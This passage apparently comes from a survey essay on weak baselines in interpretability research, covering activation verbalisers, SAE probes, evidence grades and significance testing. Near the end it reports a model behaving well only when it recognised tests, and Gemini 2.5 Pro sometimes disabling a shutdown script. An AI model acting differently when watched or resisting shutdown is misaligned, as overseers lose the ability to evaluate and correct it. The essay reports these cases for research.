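A description can also be true and still reveal nothing about the model beyond the text it was reading. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this on a benchmark used in earlier studies, with questions such as which currency a country uses. The verbalisers received activations and the question. The baseline was the same language model, given the original text and the question but no activations.

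| Average accuracy over six kinds of fact | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbaliser, activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained verbaliser, activation of the last token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The untrained verbaliser produced one answer for each layer and got credit if any of them was right. Despite this advantage, it did much worse than the input-only baseline.

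The verbalisers must have used the activations, since they had no other way to learn which country the text was about. But they may have recovered just the country's name and supplied the currency from their own knowledge, an explanation that later papers call text inversion. To see whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary language model. This two-step method averaged 0.64 on Llama, the same as the trained verbaliser, although it did better on countries' foods and worse on athletes' positions.

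A second set of experiments used facts that only the target model had learned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on biographies of invented people and asked the verbaliser about their countries, foods and hobbies. When the attributes fitted the names, the trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%, and the verbaliser's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, apparently because it was guessing from the names. When both the names and attributes were made up, every method scored zero.

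They also reversed the roles by training the verbaliser, instead of the target, on the facts. A faithful verbaliser should have had nothing to report, but the trained one gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten values, but none could have come from facts learned by the target.

The zero scores are weaker evidence against verbalisers than they look. On a larger version of the invented-people dataset, a logistic regression trained directly on the target's activations averaged only 25%. The facts may have been hard for any method to read at that point in the model. If so, the test was too hard to separate good verbalisers from bad ones.

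### Replies to the input-only baseline

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test with shuffled attributes. Their oracles received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, and had never been trained on the fine-tuned model. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The prompt contained no hint of the answers, so some of the information must have come from the fine-tuned weights. They also found that simple prompting worked well for detecting hallucinations, and caution that oracles may not be the best tool for many practical problems.

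Text inversion remains a concern. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that public oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and that inversion explained many of their apparent successes. The oracles had, after all, learned largely by predicting nearby words.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) respond with better training and stricter tests. In one test, they give the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different texts and check whether its answers differ. In another, they ask it why a model is about to abandon its line of reasoning. On this second test, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The model under study scored lower than 2.10 when it answered the same question after reading the whole text.

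But that baseline had no special training. Bauer and colleagues also trained a model on the same objective with the text in place of the activations. It performed similarly to the oracles in an early run, though they don't consider the run reliable enough to count as strong evidence. If the result holds up, oracles would have no advantage for monitoring a model whose text is available, but they could still show which activation contains a piece of information. Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on specific detection tasks, where the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them.

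The difficulty is partly inherent, because an unmodified model computes its activations from the text, and another copy of the model can compute the same activations by reading that text. An input-only baseline therefore has access to all the information the oracle receives, though it may not be able to use it. This argument does not hold when the model under study has different weights from the copy.

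*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three fine-tuned copies of one model read the same text, and a verbaliser trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each. Text inversion would have given the same answer each time, so the differences are good evidence that the descriptions can reflect something in the model itself.

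Fine-tuned models also have a simple baseline. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves a strong trace in its activations, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's is often enough to reveal the subject. They steer the model with this difference and translate it into likely words, without training a verbaliser.

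Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared it with both kinds of trained system. They used three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on one of three topics: bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. A language model used each method's output to write a hypothesis about each copy, and the hypotheses were graded from 1 to 5. The last column shows the grades for a language model that could question the original and fine-tuned models but saw no activations.

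| Fine-tuned on | Activation difference | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods that use activations beat questioning, so the activations helped. The method that trains no verbaliser did best on average, but the oracle beat it on financial advice, and three fine-tuned copies of one model are a small sample. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method still needs about 100 trial runs to tune its steering strength. Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoder's deficit to its tendency to open with the genre and format of a text. The grading model treated these labels as the main finding and often missed the financial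 or medical advice mentioned after them.

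## Why do weak baselines persist?

Most of the simple methods that have matched newer ones are decades old and need little computing power, so the first paper on a new method could usually have included them. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with PCA, but in many other cases the strong baseline came from a later study. Researchers have proposed several explanations for weak baselines, including the lack of ground truth, unequal effort and rewards for novelty. The evidence in interpretability is mainly individual cases, but reviews of other fields help to show which explanations are well supported.

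### A forum post and its correction

In 2024, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels published early results on SAE probes in a post on an alignment research forum, titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" The post came out of a two-week research sprint and covered about 60 datasets. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, especially when training examples were scarce or mislabelled.

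Kantamneni and Engels compared SAE probes with five kinds of baseline and used whichever baseline scored best on the test data, which helped the baselines. SAE probes still had the higher AUC in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, SAE probes beat the baselines on more than 40% of datasets.

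A win rate doesn't account for the size of the wins and losses. The SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there were few training examples. A win rate also gives little information about what a user would gain, because the user doesn't know in advance which datasets the SAE probe will win on.

In February 2025, the two researchers expanded the study into the paper on 113 datasets. They retitled the post and wrote at the top that their results were now substantially more negative and that SAE probes were not a useful addition after all. The original text and its conclusion remain below.

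*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains the change with three examples. Promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

The first concerns how they chose between methods. On some very noisy datasets, they had used the highest test AUC among the available methods as the result. A real user has to choose using validation data, and when they did the same, they couldn't reliably pick the better method. Taking the highest test score makes almost any additional method look useful. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each measured AUC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The higher of the two scores is then 0.011 above the true value on average, so adding the second method appears to raise AUC by 0.011 even though there is no real improvement. This false gain is smaller when both methods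 are tested on the same examples, because they share some of their error.

In the second example, they had believed that only SAE probes could reveal flaws in a dataset. Their mentor and co-author Neel Nanda suggested running an ordinary logistic regression probe over general text as a sanity check, and they were surprised to find that this probe revealed the flaws too. In the third example, the max-pooling comparison, much of the SAE's gain disappeared when the baseline could also use the whole text.

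These changes don't fully explain why the result on wrong labels reversed. The post used an SAE with one million latents and reported how often it won. The paper used one with 16,000 latents, included more datasets and averaged the differences in AUC. The changes in SAE size, datasets and metric could each have contributed.

Kantamneni and Engels write that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Their account is unusually good evidence of how a weak comparison can survive for months without anyone acting in bad faith. A favourable result gave them less reason to look for a better baseline, and in one of the three cases they found one only after someone else suggested it.

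### Four other fields

Researchers have found similar problems well outside AI alignment. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, compared LDA with the best published result on each of ten datasets. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, reran neural networks that recommend items such as films and articles. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended that work.

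*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow faster with neural networks than with standard numerical methods. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested neural networks that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when an experiment turns one or two genes up or down.

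| Study | Sample | Result | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 10 randomly selected datasets | LDA achieved 85% to 100% of the best method's improvement over guessing | LDA |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 12 neural recommenders with reproducible results | Simple methods could beat 11 (92%) | Nearest neighbours, linear models |
| McGreivy and Hakim | 76 articles claiming to beat standard methods | 60 (79%) used a weak baseline | Efficient numerical solvers |
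| Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 7 deep learning models | None consistently beat the baselines | Sums, averages, a linear model |

The four results do not measure the same thing. Hand did not test whether claims of progress were false, but how much the newer methods had added. If m₀ is the error rate from always guessing the most common class, m_L the error rate of LDA and m_T that of the best method, LDA's share of the improvement is

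(m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T)

On a dataset of image segments, the three error rates were 76%, 8.3% for LDA and 1.4% for the best method. LDA achieved 91% of the improvement from 76% to 1.4%, but it also made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. The same results can therefore make LDA look almost as good as the best method or much worse, depending on which comparison is used.

Hand argued that such small gains often disappear in use, partly because the data change. A bank's classification tree predicted defaults on two-year loans better than LDA did. But the bank would have had to wait two years to learn which customers in its training data had defaulted, and by then the tree's advantage had faded.

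Friedman (2006) replied in *Comment* that overhyped methods can still represent important progress. Hand agreed in *Rejoinder* that there had been substantial advances and said he questioned only their size in practice.

In the first recommender study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could reproduce only seven of 18 papers from leading conferences. Simple methods often beat six of the seven. On a dataset called Epinions, one network's top five suggestions included a correct item for 42% of users, compared with 54% when everyone was recommended the most popular items. The seventh network clearly beat the simplest baselines, but it did not beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011 on every measure.

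McGreivy and Hakim counted a baseline as weak if the comparison broke either of two rules. The first rule is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. For example, a solver might need 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.1%, while a network needs 1 second to reach 2%. The network looks 100 times faster, but on a coarser grid the solver might reach 2% in half a second. The second rule is to use an efficient solver for the equation in question.

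A weak baseline doesn't prove the claim is false. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the numerical method did better in seven. In the other three, the network was still better, but by a smaller margin. One speed-up fell from 1,000 times to seven times. They chose mainly highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

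In the gene experiments, the most striking baseline requires only addition. To predict the activity of every gene after changing genes A and B together, it takes the measurements after changing each one alone:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

where y₀ is the activity in untreated cells. This formula assumes that the two changes never interact, and it uses no data on pairs. All the networks, which had trained on 62 pairs, had larger errors on 62 new ones.

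### Effort and the choice of rival

The best-documented cause is that researchers put more work into their own method than into the baselines. In most of the recommender papers, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found too little information about how the researchers had tuned the baselines. Two papers used the test data to decide how long to train the new network. Hand had expected such a bias because inventors know best how to get good results from their own methods. The forum post shows the same bias in interpretability, although one case can't show how common it is.

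McGreivy and Hakim also blame a lack of expertise, since choosing a good solver for a fluid equation can be hard even for specialists. That explanation is less plausible in interpretability, where the strong baseline is often logistic regression.

Weak baselines also persist because researchers choose baselines that resemble the new method or share its restrictions. Papers often compared new neural recommenders only with older neural recommenders. One of these, neural collaborative filtering, had become a standard baseline even though simple methods beat it on one of its two original datasets and a linear model beat it on the other. Once a weak method becomes the standard, every later method that beats it seems to be progress.

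The gene studies include a subtler example of a weak baseline. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that the linear model in one earlier comparison seemed to predict no change for any gene absent from its training data, which meant it could not do the task.

Interpretability has several examples of weak baselines, including the probes that Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues limited to 32 raw coordinates and the last-token baseline that Gallifant and colleagues compared with SAE latents from the whole text. Although the practice is well documented, there is little documentation of why researchers do it. Convenience would explain it just as well as a desire to make their own method look better.

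### Proxy scores and freedom of analysis

Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that SAE research came to rely on proxy scores because nobody knows which concepts a language model uses. Reconstruction error is easy to calculate and reduce, but better reconstruction has not reliably made SAEs more useful as probes. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that interpretability has no agreed standard of success, whereas in most of machine learning a new method has to do better on established benchmarks.

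Researchers' reliance on proxies is well documented, but it is less certain that this causes weak baselines, because the problem is just as visible in fields with a clear standard. Researchers can check a recommender's predictions against what users chose, and they can measure the error of a fluid simulation directly. A lack of ground truth may still make weak comparisons harder to notice, since researchers can't check a list of SAE latents against the right answer.

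A weak baseline also leaves researchers more freedom in how they analyse their results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that conclusions about circuits flipped at a rate of 0.73 when the analysis changed from one defensible version to another. Holding the metric constant lowered this rate by only 0.14, even though the metric was the most influential single choice.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws a parallel with the replication crisis in psychology, where questionable research practices produced many false positives. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) adds that studies often don't make clear what quantity they are trying to measure. Even a carefully designed score can then reward structure that is no better than a random baseline. All this shows that interpretability researchers have plenty of room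 to reach a favourable result, by accident or on purpose, but not how often they do.

### Missing failures and rewards for novelty

The strongest evidence of selective reporting comes from research on fluid equations. McGreivy and Hakim compared 76 articles that claimed to beat standard solvers with 60 on a type of network that researchers know to be slower than those solvers. In the first group, 80% of abstracts reported speed or amount of computation relative to a standard method, compared with 8% in the second group, where only 12% of articles mentioned it anywhere. Researchers who expect a method to be slow may be interested in something other than speed, which could explain part of this gap. But in a wider sample, 220 of the 232 abstracts that reported any results reported only positive ones, and none reported only negative ones.

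None of the interpretability studies considered here contains a comparable count. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task. In one, latents separated geographic information less well than neurons did. In the other, changing latents removed knowledge about biological weapons less effectively than existing methods did. They also listed three positive studies, each of which examined a single example in detail, with baselines of varying quality.

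These numbers are too small to show that researchers were hiding failures, since few may have run such tests. Negative results have become much more common since then. Google DeepMind's team, for example, published its own when it gave SAE research a lower priority.

Many researchers believe that the field rewards the wrong things. Orgad and colleagues argue that a paper can be accepted for a new method without showing any use for it, while reviewers may dismiss work that demonstrates a practical use as mere engineering. Emmons, after showing how much of CCS's success came from its contrast pairs, suspected that academics value new loss functions more than better data. These are the judgements of experienced researchers, but neither is backed by a measurement of how reviewers treat papers with strong and weak baselines.

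McGreivy and Hakim likewise expect articles with weak baselines to attract more citations, other things being equal. Their own data show no clear advantage, though this is a rough check that doesn't account for the articles' age or subject. The 14 articles with fair baselines had a median of 25.5 citations, compared with 18.5 for the 60 with weak baselines. The mean was higher for articles with weak baselines (87, compared with 64) because a few of them were cited extremely often.

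Publication on forums may also contribute, because a post can appear within weeks and without formal review. The SAE post fits this explanation. However, all 18 of the first recommender papers had passed review at leading conferences, so peer review does not guarantee a strong baseline. The forum also made the correction easy to find, because it appears at the top of the same page as the original claim.

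Access to the models may matter more than where the work is published. Shi and colleagues note that several important measurements come from companies' own reports on models that outsiders can't examine. Other researchers can read how the company ran its comparison but can't add a baseline to it. Anyone with enough computing power can add one for open models such as Gemma, which is how researchers found many of the ties between interpretability methods and baselines.

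### Bias in the other direction

Researchers trying to show that a simple method is good enough have the same freedom to choose tasks, settings and scores. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings for each of their baselines on each dataset, but for the neural methods they mostly reused the settings reported as best in the original papers. They defended this unequal tuning on the grounds that the data and code were the same, and planned to tune the neural methods again later.

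Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly used the gene models' default settings and limited training to three days. They asked the models' creators to check their code for mistakes. One group sent a correction that made its own model perform worse, so the published comparison uses the original code.

The most serious challenge to their result is that squared error can favor a baseline that identifies none of the genes that respond. Suppose that changing one gene raises the activity of 10 others by 2 units and leaves 990 unchanged. A baseline that always predicts no change has a total squared error of 10 × 2² = 40. A network that predicts all 10 increases exactly, but is wrong by 0.25 on each of the other genes, has a larger error of 990 × 0.25² ≈ 62.

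*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) tested whether 13 scores could clearly distinguish a very good prediction from an uninformative one across 14 datasets. Squared error often failed this test. On scores that passed, deep learning models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear model, and in some cases even the additive baseline. *Diversity by Design* (2025) similarly argues that the many genes that don't respond dilute the biological signal and push models toward predicting the average.

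An earlier benchmark, *PerturBench* (2024), criticised Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues for using only squared error. The published version of their paper adds other scores, including the correlation between predicted and observed changes, and reaches the same result. But Miller and colleagues found that such correlations are often poorly calibrated too. If most experiments disturb cells in a similar way, predicting the average disturbance gives a high correlation. *Systema*, a separate study of ten datasets, also found that simple averages did about as well as established models on the usual scores.

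In a November 2025 talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze acknowledged that a shared disturbance favours the average. They also pointed out that scoring only the genes that change most leaves no negative examples. In the example above, a model that predicted an increase of 2 for all 1,000 genes would get a perfect score.

The choice of data can also make a baseline look stronger. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen predicted how a gene would respond by taking a majority vote over its responses in the training data. This method was 62% to 80% accurate on curated benchmarks but far less accurate on the full, unfiltered data.

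The dispute over gene models continues, and a recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says "the jury is still out". In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported another success for a simple method, on four datasets and a somewhat different task.

Negative results may also attract attention, but none of these studies measures whether they do. Eight more benchmarks critical of deep learning appeared after Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues released the first version of their paper. This could be because negative results had become fashionable or because several groups had found the same weakness.

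Some comparisons in interpretability also lean toward the simple method. In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues pick different partly frozen SAEs for different tests, and Balasubramanian and Feizi report an unusually low SAE steering score in their comparison with HARP.

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* raised the same question about the corrected SAE probing study. The commenter objected to its use of a single layer for all 113 tasks and proposed letting the user choose among layers as well as methods. Someone replied that the single layer does favour the baselines somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

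## Which baseline norms would make claims of progress credible?

Specifying which comparison each kind of claim needs would help more than requiring every interpretability paper to include a baseline. For example, a control that tests whether a probe is useful can't test whether the model learned the property during training. A general requirement would change little, because most papers with weak comparisons already include a baseline.

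### A control for each kind of claim

| Claim | Control it needs | What such a control has revealed |
|---|---|---|
| The method performs better | Well-tuned simple methods with the same data, labels and tokens | An attention-pooled baseline removed much of the SAE's gain from reading a whole text |
| Training created the structure | The same analysis of an untrained network, or of an SAE with random weights | On Pythia-6.9B, latents from trained and random networks had overlapping interpretability scores |
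| The model represents more than word associations | The same probe on static word embeddings | Word vectors reached an R² of 0.5 to 0.6 on the coordinates of places |
| The model uses the property | Interventions on the activations, compared with random changes | A pain direction altered a model's choices far more often than random directions did |

These controls aren't interchangeable. Llama 2's activations would probably predict latitude much better than an untrained network's, and GloVe vectors would probably predict it better than random vectors. Those comparisons alone would show that learning from text matters, but not that a language model adds anything to word associations.

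### Grading the evidence

In October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues proposed grades of evidence for four claims about SAE latents. The table below condenses their grades. Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, not to a whole paper.

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A latent's description is right | Selected examples that activate it | It predicts activity on unseen positive and negative examples | It survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and distinguishes the latent from similar ones |
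| Latents predict or diagnose something | Correlation in the training data | Held-out performance compared with a relevant baseline | Matched supervision, tests of generalisation and calibration, checks for confounding and data leakage |
| A latent has a role in the mechanism | Latents that are active together, or changes in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Counterfactual inputs, control of reconstruction error, tests of other pathways |
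| Latents can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Matched selection and rival methods, with tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

The moderate grade for prediction requires "a relevant baseline", but only the top grade requires matched supervision. Gallifant and colleagues could claim the moderate grade for their SAE classifiers, although their raw-activation baseline used only the last token. A comparison with an unfair baseline is hard to interpret, so the minimum standard should arguably include matching.

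The table also omits random controls, though the survey's text discusses them. A latent for the word "cat" could therefore get the top grade for its description even if the network was untrained. Word statistics and variation between seeds are missing too, so a single lucky run could in principle get the top grade.

The moderate grade for mechanisms is the most questionable, as the survey's own example shows. The example adapts a 2024 argument by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues. A toy model has three internal numbers and outputs the sum of the second and third. Input A produces (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1, and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. The first number differs between the inputs but never affects the output, while the second would affect the output if it changed but is zero for both inputs.

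A researcher now patches the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from A into B, which means giving B the value that A has along v:

h_B + v(v·(h_A − h_B)) = (1, 1, 0)

As predicted, the patch changes B's output to 1, the same as A's. But A's output comes entirely from the third number, which the patch leaves alone. The patch takes its signal from a number that doesn't affect the output and writes it into one the model wasn't using. Copying one number at a time reveals the mistake, because only the third changes the output.

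An SAE introduces a further complication. If a researcher edits some latents and replaces the activation with the new reconstruction, the model's behaviour may change because of the SAE's reconstruction error. The remedy is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

With no edit, z′ = z and the activation is unchanged. The formula removes one source of error but doesn't ensure that h′ is an activation the model would ever produce.

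Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that in such cases a paper should state whether its claim is causal, how it identifies the cause and which assumptions this requires. It should also test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Under this norm, the researcher in the toy example would have had to state the assumption that the patch acts on a route the model normally uses, and someone might then have checked it. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. They chose the ten deliberately, but a second audit with two human coders and a sample of 30 also found no such section.

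### What existing proposals would catch

Farquhar and colleagues proposed their experiments on CCS as sanity checks for later methods. A researcher adds a distraction to the prompts and reports how well the method predicts both the distraction and the truth. These checks would have cast doubt on the original argument for CCS, and reporting every seed would have revealed CCS's instability.

A method could pass the checks without finding what a model knows. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to ignore irrelevant words such as "banana" and "shed" but still to confuse the model's knowledge with the beliefs of people it can imitate. A political group's beliefs can obey the laws of probability as well as true beliefs do. Collin Burns had suggested that there might be few features that obey these laws, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues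 think there are probably many, since predicting internet text requires keeping track of what many kinds of people believe.

For SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues set out a minimal protocol in an appendix:

1. Train the three partly frozen baselines alongside the new SAE, with identical data and settings.
2. Run all of them on every test that the paper uses to argue that its SAE learned meaningful features.
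3. Use several seeds where feasible.
4. Interpret the gap on each test separately, without a single verdict of pass or fail.

An SAE with nearly frozen directions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. Running the protocol would therefore have exposed the common mistake of inferring from a high score that an SAE has learned its features. Training one of these SAEs takes about 12 hours on a single A100, so three baselines with three seeds each take 108 hours. That is practical for most groups that train SAEs at this scale, but much less so for the largest dictionaries.

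The protocol randomises only the SAE. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes randomising the network and treating the result as a hypothesis test. The researcher applies the same interpretability method to B randomised networks and counts how many score at least as high as the real one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 19 random networks matches the trained network's score, p = 1/20 = 0.05. With only five random networks, p can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17. According to the paper, no artefact of this kind can remain if the randomisation resets all the weights. That conclusion is too strong for claims about meaning, because a trained network can differ from a random one merely by having learned which words occur together.

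Chanin applied similar controls to the benchmarks themselves. One control shuffled the directions of a public SAE's latents and left its encoder unchanged. The other was an SAE with random weights but about as many active latents as the real one.

| Test | Real SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
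| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents are active, so they provide no evidence that the directions are right. The random SAE's probing score of 0.744 is the floor for that test, though it would look respectable on its own. Chanin also used artificial data to test a perfect SAE, whose latents were the true features. Spurious Correlation Removal, one of the tests in the suite, ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. A benchmark that ranks a perfect SAE below so many imperfect ones should not be used to decide which design is better, however many baselines a paper includes.

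Using many datasets guards against results that hold on only one, such as Anthropic's finding that an SAE classifier transferred better to translated prompts about biological weapons. It also reduces noise. For probing with one latent, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.009 with five datasets and 0.001 with Kantamneni and colleagues' 113. If errors on different datasets were independent, the extra datasets alone would reduce it by a factor of √(113/5), or about 4.8, to roughly 0.002. The 113-dataset test also chooses its regularisation by cross-validation, which may account for some of the improvement. With five latents, the drop was much smaller, from 0.003 to 0.002.

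Lamsiyah and colleagues ask that both methods in a comparison get the same labels and tuning budget, a rule that would have exposed the neural recommenders whose baselines had received little tuning. But an equal budget could mean the same number of settings or the same amount of computing power, and these are very different rules. Trying 35 settings of a logistic regression on stored activations might take minutes, while training 35 SAEs of the size Korznikov and colleagues used would take 420 hours. At a minimum, researchers should report how many settings they tried for each method and how they chose among them, so that readers can see which method was tuned more.

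Matching also lets researchers tell which part of a method helps. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose combining several dictionaries with the same rules for selecting latents and deciding when to steer. Probes and steering directions taken directly from the activations would go through the same tests. This design would have settled whether Arad and colleagues' selected latents steer better than a difference of means.

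One norm is to choose settings using only validation data. The early forum post on SAE probes violated it, as did the two recommender papers that used test data to decide when to stop training. Choosing settings on test data inflates the reported score, and the bias grows with the number of settings tried. Suppose a researcher tries 35 equally good settings whose test scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, and reports the best score. That score will be about 0.021 too high on average. If the researcher instead picks the setting on separate validation data and then tests it once, the selection inflates only the validation score. The quiver test of Kantamneni and colleagues follows this norm by design.

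### When is a gap of 0.01 an advantage?

Suppose a new detector has an AUC of 0.91 and a tuned logistic regression has 0.90. Repeating the evaluation with five seeds gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.01. Chanin's formula for comparing two single runs has three parts:

- The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01 = 0.0141.
- The standard deviation is itself an estimate from five runs, so the test uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95% threshold is 2.78.
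- The smallest reliable difference is 2.78 × 0.0141 = 0.039, or 3.93 standard deviations.

The observed gap is a quarter of that, so the comparison hasn't shown an advantage.

If 0.91 and 0.90 are each the average of five runs, the threshold is lower. Chanin's general formula for S runs per method is t × s × √(2/S), with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. For five runs, this gives 2.31 × 0.01 × 0.63 = 0.015, or about one and a half standard deviations, so the gap of 0.01 is too small. Chanin's text puts the five-run threshold at roughly one standard deviation, or 0.010, which would make the gap a borderline success. If the gap stayed at 0.01, it would become reliable at about nine runs per method.

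Pairing the runs can make the comparison more precise. In the simplest design, both methods use the same split of the data in each run, and the researcher analyses the five differences between their scores. If these are 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, their average is 0.010 and their standard deviation is only 0.0016, so the 95% interval runs from 0.008 to 0.012. The detector is reliably better on this dataset, even though each method's scores vary much more than the differences do. It might still do worse on another dataset, because rerunning with new seeds doesn't test how a result varies between tasks.

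Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the methods are equal either. With single runs, the detector's estimated advantage is 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.049. At the top of that range, the detector would misorder half as many pairs as logistic regression.

To show equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, both succeed if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the chosen margin. The following results assume a margin of 0.02, unpaired runs and an unchanged gap of 0.01:

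| Runs per method | 95% interval (difference from zero) | 90% interval (equivalence) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.005 to 0.025 | −0.002 to 0.022 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 10 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.002 to 0.018 | A real difference, but smaller than the margin |

With ten runs, the new detector is significantly better, but the difference is small enough to count as equivalent in practice. The choice of margin then matters more than the significance test. A margin of 0.02 may be fine for sorting film reviews but far too wide for a monitor that reads millions of conversations. Many ties reported in interpretability have no stated margin, so readers often can't tell whether the methods are close enough to treat as the same or the experiment was too small to distinguish them.

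### Do baselines hold back exploration?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for a stricter approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for problems researchers expect to face with future ones. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new methods only when these fail.

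One of its examples comes from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved well because it recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. In another case, DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so the team did not need more elaborate tools.

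Some researchers worry that such demands discourage open-ended research. DeepMind's post suggests letting researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before they look for a proxy task that confirms what they found. That is a sensible way to protect exploration, but choosing the task afterwards also lets them pick one that favors their method. They would still need to run the baselines on it, preferably with data they had not explored. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which DeepMind regards as unusually good at exploratory work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the work. This fits a norm that applies when researchers claim an advantage rather than when they begin an experiment.

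A related objection is that new methods need time to mature. One commenter on the post thought that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding results within ten years would steer researchers away from such discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and says part of the field should pursue it, though its team members disagree about how much. It expects such work to attract too many researchers anyway, because they enjoy it.

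Neither side has data on which approach produces more breakthroughs. But a norm can require papers to include a strong baseline without requiring their methods to beat it. A paper can report that an immature method loses to logistic regression and explain why it might improve. Without that comparison, nobody can tell later whether the method has improved. DeepMind says that in the first six months of its research on SAEs, when it was tracking reconstruction and sparsity, it learned little about whether they would work. It says it learned far more once it used tasks with baselines.

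### Usefulness and understanding

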